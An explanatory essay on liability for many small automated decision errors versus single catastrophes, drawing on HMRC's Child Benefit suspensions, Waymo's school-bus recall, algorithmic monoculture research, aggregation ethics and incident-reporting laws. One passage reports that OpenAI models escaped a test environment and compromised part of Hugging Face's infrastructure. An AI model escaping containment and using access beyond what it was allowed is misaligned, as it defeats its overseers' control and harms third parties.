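# Liability for many small automated errors compared with single catastrophes

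## The same loss from many small errors or from one accident

Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. In the United States, judges worked out most of the rules case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), and the typical case involves a single event, such as a car crash or a surgeon's removal of the wrong leg. Automated systems can also cause harm without any such event. One that decides insurance claims or benefit payments may get thousands wrong, each error costing one person a modest amount, and the total loss can match that of a disaster. Courts, regulators and the organizations that run these systems respond very differently to the two kinds of loss.

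Suppose System A decides ten million claims for payment a year and gets 1% wrong. A wrong decision costs the claimant $200 on average, so the year's 100,000 errors cost $20 million. System B drives trucks on ten million trips a year and goes wrong once, causing a crash that also costs $20 million. A's loss is an *aggregate harm*, the total from many separate decisions, while B's is a *single-incident harm*, which comes from one identifiable event. The *operator* is the company or public body that uses such a system to make decisions, and the *vendor* is the firm that builds or supplies it. A's 1% is its *error rate*, the share of its decisions that are wrong by the standard the law or the operator should have applied.

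In accounting terms, A and B are almost the same, because A loses $2 per decision and B loses $2 per trip. They first differ in how someone finds out that anything went wrong.

### Who notices, complains and investigates

Nobody has to search for B's crash, and in the US the operator must report it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sets the reporting rules in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). If an automated driving system was engaged and someone died or went to the hospital, the company must report the crash within five days of learning of it. Less serious crashes of driverless vehicles go into a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, as do some with less damage.

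A's average error costs a fifth of that sum, and the claimant may be the only person who can spot it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that no system yet tracks harms from AI, so the number of reported cases is only a minimum.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, ran something close to System A in 2025. It pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families and wanted to stop paying those who had moved abroad. Using flight records matched against its list of claimants, it opened 23,794 inquiries between August and October and suspended payment in each case before hearing from the family. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 59% of these claimants turned out to be eligible. The flight records included people who had booked but never flown, and missed people who came home by ferry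 or across the Irish land border. In a pilot, HMRC had first looked for each claimant in its payroll records, which removed 12% of the matches. It dropped that step for the rollout because the temporary staff lacked the experience to do it. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend, so the case isn't a pure System A, although the gaps in the data were the same for everyone.

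HMRC was slow to see the trouble because it tracked how many claims broke the rules and how much money it had saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of September 15 to 2,156 in the week of October 13, much faster than open inquiries did. Formal complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC realized around the middle of October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 new inquiries in the week of October 20, more than in any other week. By then the press and a parliamentary committee were asking questions. The audit followed articles in the Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

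Flat complaint figures are weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because most people who get a bad decision don't contest it. In 2024 insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in a thousand, and that insurers upheld 66% of the decisions appealed. Many of the denials were presumably correct, and people with a good case may appeal more often than others. Still, at that rate A's 100,000 errors would produce about 310 appeals a year, or six a week, in an office that decides over 190,000 claims a week.

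Investigators are also better equipped for B. When Waymo's robotaxis began passing stopped school buses, NHTSA opened a defect investigation on October 17, 2025; its case file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the prompt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, also investigated the incidents in Austin. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions. These were repeated small errors, but they happened on roads, where two federal bodies already had the staff and powers to investigate.

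There may be no such body for A. An auditor can examine a public scheme, though the National Audit Office did not review individual claims. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that existing frameworks assess AI incidents one at a time and so miss cumulative harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) likewise argues that AI safety in general focuses on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents, which leaves out harm that builds up through daily use.

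### Who sues and who pays

A victim who wants money from an unwilling operator usually has to sue in *tort*, the body of law on wrongful acts that cause harm. The most common tort is *negligence*, which is roughly carelessness that causes harm. The Congressional Research Service says the person suing must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, it fell short of that duty, the victim suffered an injury the law recognizes, and the shortfall caused the injury. B's victims would try to show that a careful operator would have kept that truck off the road, while A's would have to show that a careful operator would have made fewer errors, or would at least have avoided the one that harmed them.

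Under *strict liability*, a defendant is liable however careful it was. The main example is the sale of a defective product. If a faulty sensor caused B's crash, the victims could claim from the sensor's seller on this basis. A's claimants would first have to persuade a court that software for deciding claims is a product.

To prove *causation*, a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link between them is direct enough for the law to count it. After B's crash, engineers can reconstruct the last few seconds. Each of A's claimants has to show that a correct decision would have been in their favor, and may need to know how the system reached the wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms from AI can be hard to trace to a specific design choice, with responsibility spread over developers, application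 builders, deployers and users.

B's few victims would split $20 million in *damages*, the money a court awards to make good a loss, which is enough to attract lawyers and expert witnesses. Each of A's victims would recover about $200, less than a lawyer charges for an hour or two of work. Courts have also generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are most of what A causes, than for bodily injury or property damage.

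The usual solution to the $200 problem is a *class action*, in which a few people sue on behalf of many with similar claims, if they meet the court's requirements. This may be the only realistic way for A's victims to get into court, though B's hardly need it. Class actions over automated errors can succeed. Medicaid beneficiaries in Tennessee brought one in 2020 over the state's system for deciding who qualifies for public health coverage, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had broken the law. The consulting firm Deloitte had built that system under a contract worth $1.12 billion over a decade, but the suit did not name it as a defendant, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*.

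*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites estimates that liability insurers cover 90% of all payments to tort victims. B's operator would probably have a policy, and after a $20 million claim the insurer would want to know a lot about the trucks. In A's case most of the loss stays with the claimants, because most of them never ask for compensation. HMRC offered it to those who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in all, to 51 people. About 14,000 eligible claimants had lost their payments for a time, so this is about 23 pence each. HMRC did reinstate the benefit itself, and the compensation was only for the harm done in between. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation, but a scheme that pays only those who apply and prove their loss would produce a low figure whether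 the harm was large or small.

### One rule applied to everyone

Nothing so far depends much on A being a machine. A thousand clerks deciding 10,000 claims each, with the same error rate, would also make 100,000 errors, and their victims would also be slow to complain. The difference is in how the errors relate to one another. If the clerks' mistakes are unrelated (one misreads dates, another is tired on Fridays), they are spread across the claimants, and the yearly total will rarely differ from 100,000 by more than about 600. If one clerk wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant can apply again, and the next clerk will very likely get it right.

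A's errors are *correlated*, meaning they share a cause, such as a single faulty rule that the system applies to everyone. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income, is a well-known example. The errors all fall on the people whom the rule mishandles, and those people get the same answer if they apply again. Creel and Hellman (2022) warn in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one system can replace a thousand human deciders, each with their own good, biased and arbitrary criteria, and will then misjudge the same people wherever it is used.

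Correlation also changes what an average error rate means. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that A's rule mishandles a group that files a tenth of the claims. The long-run error rate is still 1%, but on average nine years in ten have no errors and the other has a million, costing $200 million. In this respect A can look a lot like B. An operator could safely budget $20 million a year for the clerks' errors, but the same budget for A would be far too high in most years and far too low in the others.

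The shared cause may affect more than one operator. At least 25 US states have hired Deloitte to build or run their benefit eligibility systems, and over a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same screening tool for job candidates. In an early formal treatment, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before.

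Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that, at least in hiring, sharing an algorithm does not shut more people out. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of candidates go without one however many algorithms the employers use. That seems right for jobs, but it doesn't apply to System A, where the number of valid claims isn't fixed and a wrong refusal doesn't free up a place for somebody else. Their other point, that faults may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on a single algorithm, does apply to System A.

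HMRC's experience supports this. Once it had restored a simplified payroll check, it could run the check across the suspended claims, and by mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. If a thousand clerks had made unrelated mistakes, someone would have to reopen the files one by one to correct them.

A correction can reach every affected vehicle without fixing the problem. Waymo traced the school bus problem to its software. It considered its recent fixes good enough to keep driving in school districts where the authorities had asked it to stop, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and every affected one had already received the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Eleven months later, the regulator was asking whether the fix had worked,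 Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the incidents on record came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Closer monitoring after the publicity could explain part of that, and NHTSA has only opened a query. State benefit systems can be even harder to correct. Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer with the National Health Law Program, told KFF Health News that they have no automatic switch to stop errors.

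Whether an operator can find the victims depends on what it stored. A computer system can log every decision and the data behind it. With good logs, A's operator could rerun the year's ten million claims under the corrected rule and list everyone it owes. HMRC's records were less complete. It sent claimants who had traveled to other European countries a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, which it now accepts was not appropriate. It could not tell the auditors how many people received the letter, because the data were in a format it could not easily extract.

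### Small harms, unlikely harms and minor decisions

People often call A's errors "low stakes", which can mean three things. The harm may be small, as when a claimant loses $200 and nothing more. The harm may be improbable, however severe it would be. Each of A's claims has a 1% chance of going wrong, and each of B's trips has a one in ten million chance of a catastrophe. Or the decision may be minor for the operator, as one of 190,000 that week, but serious for the person who receives it.

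HMRC did not separate the probability of an error from its severity before rolling out the scheme. In its impact assessment, it predicted that the scheme would catch eligible families, but less than 1% of all recipients, and that they would face a "small additional administrational burden" in confirming their entitlement. The percentage was about right, but the burden on some families was much heavier than predicted. They told reporters about the sudden loss of income, demands for repayment, and the strain of handing over bank statements and medical records to prove that they lived at home.

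An error that is minor for the operator can be serious for the person it affects. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare inflammatory disease, takes eight medications a day, one of them to keep her heart rate from spiking and causing a stroke. In September 2025 the state refused her Medicaid coverage. According to the lawyer who helped her overturn the decision, the state had not registered her as disabled, so it used the wrong income formula. Noon paid for her drugs in cash and cut back on doctor's visits until the state approved her in January. She told KFF Health News that she had wanted to give up many times. Deloitte, which runs the system, says it found no anomalies causing routine denials of this kind, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. Whether or not the problem is systemic, an error in one of the operator's many cases left Noon without coverage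 for months.

System A's average loss of $200 is consistent with many cases like hers. If 99,000 people lose $100 each and 1,000 people lose $10,100 each, the total is still $20 million and the average $200, but 1% of the victims bear about half of the loss.

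## Whether many small harms add up to a large one

The moral case for taking System A's errors as seriously as System B's crash has three premises: a small loss is still a harm to the person who bears it, small losses to different people add up to a larger one, and equal totals give equally strong grounds for complaint. If all three hold, 100,000 errors of $200 each are as bad as one $20 million crash. Philosophers have debated each premise for decades, mostly using hypothetical cases that don't involve computers.

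### Losses too small to notice

Suppose System A rounds every payment down by $2 instead of getting 1% of its claims wrong. Claimants still lose $20 million a year, but hardly any of them notice, and a loss that nobody notices may not be a harm at all.

Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells a story by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover about small harms that add up. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one tribesman's meal. The next week they return with moral qualms. Each lunch has 100 beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The tribesmen again lose their entire lunches, although no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

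Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers example compares two cases. In the first, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch that puts a different victim in agony. In the second, each turns a dial that raises the current in all thousand machines by an amount too small to feel, leaving the victims in the same agony. According to a summary by the writer Julian Sanchez, Parfit held that the second group acts no less wrongly than the first. On this view, it isn't enough to ask what an act does in isolation. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts the conclusion but finds Parfit's main arguments for it highly questionable, including the claim that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice.

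That dispute matters less for money. A pain is arguably only as bad as it feels, but a claimant who is $2 short has lost that money whether or not they check the statement. The first premise is therefore more likely to hold for A's errors than for the cases philosophers invented to test it.

Those cases give less support to the second premise. Each tribesman loses all his beans, and the current builds up in each victim's body, whereas A's claimants each lose $2 on a claim and nothing more. A closer match would be a single bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred plates, which gives him a full lunch and leaves nobody hungry. Glover and Parfit make a good case that small harms add up within one person's life, but adding them across different people needs another argument.

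### Adding up the losses of different people

In *Should the numbers count?*, John Taurek (1977) denied that suffering adds up across people. He pointed out that minor headaches in many people do not add up to anyone having a migraine. In his main example, which *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) restates, David needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six the same chance. Applied to System A, his objection is that the losses add up to $20 million, but nobody suffers a $20 million loss.

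Taurek argued partly that David would be allowed to keep the drug if he owned it, so a stranger who has the drug may give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that this assumes that what we owe strangers can't depend on how much we ourselves would lose. Most people think it can. David may put himself first, but a bystander with nothing at stake doesn't have that excuse for ignoring the other five people. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, goes further and argues that the numbers are always relevant, though only sometimes decisive.

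Many who would save five people rather than one still refuse to add up very small harms. T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker, Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. If harms simply add up, Jones has to wait when enough people are watching. Hart notes that the same would follow even if each viewer would suffer only a fleeting itch.

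Alastair Norcross accepts this kind of conclusion, arguing that enough headaches can outweigh a life. He argues that we already act as if they do, since a lower speed limit would save lives but we accept the extra deaths so that millions of people can get home a little sooner. One reply is that each driver accepts only a tiny risk, whereas Jones is certain to suffer. This raises the separate question of whether a risk is itself a harm.

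Parfit's later argument about repetition, quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), is harder to answer. It is directed against the view that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose a million people face that choice a million times, with a different person in line for the year each time. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone 999,999 extra minutes, or about 1.9 years, so refusing to add up the minutes leaves everyone worse off.

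This argument fits automated systems better than it fits rescues, because an operator makes the same trade-off again and again. But it depends on everyone getting a turn to benefit. If the small losses keep falling on the same people, those people can't expect to gain from the policy later.

### Adding up only comparable harms

Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, take a position in between. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgments that we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm, but that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death.

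Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's rule for deciding whom to help. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. Under this rule, we should do whatever satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims. Voorhoeve develops the rationale in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). A claim counts if we could sympathize with a person who put it ahead of the strongest competing one. We might sympathize with someone who saved their own legs rather than a stranger's life, but not with someone who cured their own headache rather than save the stranger.

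On this view, the comparison between A and B depends on details that the $20 million total leaves out. If B's crash killed someone, A's $200 losses would not count in the comparison, however many there were. If the crash destroyed a large company's cargo, A's losses might well outweigh it, since a family with no savings feels the loss of $200 more than the company's shareholders feel their share of the cargo loss. A's average loss is also a poor guide, because the few claimants who lost far more than $200 could have relevant claims even if the rest don't.

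The rule has a serious consistency problem. Suppose a loss is relevant if it is at least a tenth of the largest competing loss, and an ombudsman has the staff to help only one of three groups. One person has lost $10,000, 20 people have lost $1,000 each, and 300 people have lost $100 each. The 20 rank above the one because their losses total $20,000, compared with $10,000. The 300 rank above the 20 because their losses total $30,000. But the one ranks above the 300, because a $100 loss is too small to count against a $10,000 loss. Whichever group the ombudsman helps, the rule ranks another above it. Voorhoeve has tried to deal with such cycles, but *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera, 2017) argues that the attempt fails.

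Tomlin objects that the view also breaks other plausible constraints on consistent choice. With the same one-tenth cutoff, 30 people who lost $100 each should get help before two people who lost $1,000 each. If one person who lost $10,000 is added to each side, the $100 losses no longer count but the $1,000 losses do, so the side with the $1,000 losses now comes first, even though both sides gained the same claim. Mann defends the approach against Tomlin and extends it in *The relevance view*. Still, an agency that ranked complaints with such a cutoff should expect its priorities to change for reasons that are hard to explain to the people who lost their place.

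### When one operator causes all the harm

In most of these cases somebody has to choose whom to help, whereas A's operator caused the losses and can usually pay for all of them. Each claimant has a complaint about their own $200. The operator therefore owes $200 to each of 100,000 people, and Taurek could accept this because it doesn't require adding their complaints together.

Whether small harms add up matters for other decisions, such as how much the operator should have spent on preventing errors, or whether a regulator with one team of investigators should send it to A or to B. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* considers how much force would be proportionate in an extreme case, where one person is about to inflict a tiny harm on each of a very large number of people. It suggests that in some cases such a person seems liable to be killed. That would be hard to justify if tiny harms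 to different people never added up to a large one.

Another puzzle, about people who each make no difference, mostly goes away when there is a single operator. Each bandit can say that the village would have been just as hungry without him. Shelly Kagan argues that somewhere in such a series one act must tip a victim from one noticeable state into the next, so every act carries some chance of doing real harm. Julia Nefsky replies that there need not be such a tipping point. Whichever of them is right, A's operator can't use the bandit's excuse, because it chose one rule and applied it ten million times, and a correct rule would have prevented the $20 million loss. The operator is responsible for all of the errors, even though it may fairly say that no single one was serious.

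### The same people again and again

The third premise, that equal totals give equal grounds for complaint, does not account for who bears the loss. System A could cost 100,000 people $200 once, or cost 1,000 people $200 a hundred times. Both come to $20 million, with the same number of errors and the same error rate.

Suppose A's ten million claims come from 100,000 people who each file 100 a year. If the errors were unrelated, the average person would suffer one, about 340 people would suffer five or more, and almost certainly nobody would suffer ten. If the errors share a cause, 1,000 people could each lose all 100 of their claims, a total of $20,000 per person. They are like Glover's tribesmen, who each lose every bean on their plate. Taurek's objection doesn't apply here, because each $20,000 loss falls on one person, and a loss of that size is much more likely to pass Voorhoeve's test.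 Adding up dollars gives the same total in both cases, but adding up well-being gives a larger loss in the second, because the hundredth loss of $200 usually hurts a person more than the first.

Small harms can also add up across operators. Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misjudges, and that the moral problem begins when the same algorithm shuts that person out of a broad range of opportunities. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two get no job offers, but if no two companies reject the same person, everyone gets at least two offers.

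In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure its effect in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, this ratio was generally higher for models trained on the same data than for models trained on separate samples. Building on the same large pre-trained model did not reliably raise the ratio, and in the image tests it was highest for models trained from scratch.

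Commercial products also make the same errors as each other. Toups and colleagues looked at 11 test sets, with three commercial services on each. On one set of speech recordings, the services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%, almost five times as many. Improving one service did little to fix these shared errors. On average, only 10% of a service's gains came on items that the other two both got wrong, although such items were 27% of those it could have improved on.

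The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none of them. The algorithms turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of these people would have been turned down for all four jobs. The study's own baseline, which uses each job's actual rejection rate, was also lower than the observed figure for every number of applications studied. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for any application in the next 330 days.

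The researchers ran the same check on an earlier experiment, in which other economists had sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections by different employers were roughly independent of each other. The comparison isn't perfect, since the earlier jobs were all entry-level and the outcome measured was a callback.

Pymetrics reran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant who applied somewhat more widely than people really did would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so their figures describe correlated rejections, and nobody knows how many of those were errors.

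US regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. The study also found that Black applicants' selection rate was significantly below that threshold in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Averages had hidden this problem, since no racial group fell below the threshold when all the jobs were pooled.

Having employers use different vendors may not help much if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third by chance, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. The team then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When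 each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten language models before and after *post-training*, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job candidates. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually passed over rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is presumably what an employer wants. But the share after post-training was higher for candidates over 40 (20.1%) than for younger ones with the same qualifications (14.5%).

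None of these figures shows that monoculture puts more people out of work, because the number of jobs was fixed. When Kim and colleagues simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs, hired applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, as *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) had predicted. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances when the firms shared a model, and multiplied them by about seven when the firms ranked people at random. So a shared model also reduces the advantage of people who have time to apply everywhere.

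Hedden and Raghavan doubt even that monoculture leaves the same people jobless year after year. A decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, and a mixture of algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each has one job, so B gets nothing. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets nothing. Benefit claims don't compete for a fixed number of places, so the concern about repeated exclusion is stronger for System A than for hiring, though researchers have done most of their measuring in hiring.

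When several operators share a system, each can argue that its own decision made little difference. An employer that rejects an applicant can say, perhaps truthfully, that nine others using the same tool would have rejected the applicant anyway. The employer may also have had good reason to choose the tool. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a firm can do better with the shared algorithm whatever its rival does, even when sharing makes hiring worse overall. The vendor can't argue that it made little difference, because its system produced all ten rejections.

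## What the law counts as one event

System A applied one rule and made 100,000 errors. The law could treat these as one event or as 100,000, and the choice often determines whether anyone has to report them, who pays, and how much. Four units of counting matter most. An *incident* is an event that a company must report to a regulator. A *violation* is a single breach of a statute, for which the law may set a fixed sum in damages. An *occurrence* is what an insurance policy treats as one loss. A *defect* is a fault in a product, and under US recall law it can consist of many failures. A's errors that year might count as no incidents, 100,000 violations, one occurrence and one defect.

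### Laws that require a single incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Several kinds of event qualify, some involving a single injury, but the broadest category depends on the term "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, this term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful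 human oversight.

System A isn't covered, if only because refusing valid claims is not on that list. A harder case would be a frontier model that stole $200 from each of six million bank accounts. The total is $1.2 billion, but the Act does not define "incident", so the developer could argue that there were six million of them. That argument would have been much weaker under an earlier draft, which covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature then narrowed the law by dropping "scheme, or course of conduct", although it also widened it by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

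New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments bring the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California's, its definition of catastrophic risk sets the same thresholds and requires that the harm come from a single incident. So in both states, small losses from separate incidents don't count as a catastrophe, whatever they add up to.

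There is a practical case for this, since both laws are meant for emergencies and a reporting deadline needs a starting point. A crash happens at a particular moment, but accumulated losses may pass $1 billion without anyone noticing that day. Legislators could deal with that by requiring developers to add up their losses every quarter, but the law would then be closer to financial reporting than to emergency notification.

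*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction between two ways AI could destroy or permanently cripple civilization. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken institutions until a further shock causes a collapse. A single-incident threshold fits the decisive hypothesis. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the regulator might hear nothing until the final shock, which could itself be modest.

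This only partly supports counting A's errors. In Kasirzadeh's account, the disruptions interact, and the worst harm comes at the end. A's $200 losses merely add up, and they could continue at $20 million a year for decades without causing a collapse, so the reason to count the errors has to be the losses themselves.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction involving an AI system that causes, even indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss. Providers of high-risk systems, including systems used to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits, must report serious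 incidents, normally within 15 days.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that breaches of fundamental rights should be reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods. Thousands of loans wrongly refused for the same reason could meet this test, but a single refusal would not. The footnotes also quote the definition used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which says an AI incident can be a "series of events".

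That looks promising for A's claimants, but they would face two difficulties. They would have to connect a lost payment to a fundamental right, which is easier if the rule discriminates than if it only miscalculates. They would also have to show an incident or a malfunction. The Commission lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples, but it describes a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or to meet the performance its provider has documented. If A's vendor had written in the technical documentation that 1% of decisions would be wrong, the vendor could say that A was working as described and that 100,000 errors were the expected result.

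Another category in the Act, "widespread infringement", seems to fit correlated errors. It includes a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of individuals, where the same operator follows the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time. The provider must report it within two days instead of 15. But under the Commission's draft, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the category shortens the deadline without expanding what providers must report. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, which have little in common with underpaid benefits.

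The rule about borders also fits public agencies poorly. A benefits office that wrongs a million residents of one country wouldn't qualify, while a company that wrongs far fewer people across three countries might. Counting countries is a sensible way to decide when national regulators need to coordinate, but it doesn't measure harm.

The Act's reporting rules took effect on its general start date, August 2, 2026, but they have little to apply to until the rules for high-risk systems start. The high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027, for systems in areas such as benefits, credit and hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

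Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed the breach to the EU's AI Office and the public. The breach was fairly easy to recognize as an incident because it was a single event with a date and a known victim.

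### Damages for each violation

Per-violation damages can make many small wrongs cost far more than one large one. A legislature sets a sum for each breach, and people can claim it without proving what they lost. This suits cases where the loss is real but hard to price. The total depends on what counts as a breach.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints and similar data. It provides for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, sued because employees had to scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers. White Castle argued that the time limit for suing began with her first scan after the law passed and had long since expired. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed in *Cothron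 v. White Castle* (2023), holding that a new claim arises "with every scan or transmission", as quoted by the law firm Benesch.

This saved Cothron's case but suggested that White Castle might owe damages for every scan. The company estimated that its exposure could exceed $17 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). That is about $1.8 million, or 1,800 scans at $1,000 per scan, for each of the roughly 9,500 current and former employees who might have been in the class. It seems unlikely that any court would have awarded this much, since the judges regarded the damages as discretionary. But even a small chance of a $17 billion judgment gives a company a strong reason to settle.

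The court invited the legislature to reconsider, and in August 2024 Illinois amended the Act. Collecting the same data from the same person by the same method is now a single violation, and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". For 9,500 people at $1,000 each, the total is $9.5 million, or $47.5 million at the higher rate. This change in what counts as one violation reduces the total by a factor of about 1,800, although the company's conduct is the same.

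The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already under way. At least three federal district courts and several state courts held that it didn't, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. The workers argued that the amendment changed their rights by turning thousands of violations into one, and so couldn't apply to the past. The judges answered that *Cothron* was about when a claim arises for the deadline to sue, and had not settled what a "violation" is for damages.

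That answer seems sensible well beyond fingerprint cases. Courts can count each scan separately when deciding whether someone sued in time, and count them together when calculating the payment. The same approach would let A's claimants sue over a recent error even if the faulty rule was ten years old, without entitling them to a separate large payout for every error.

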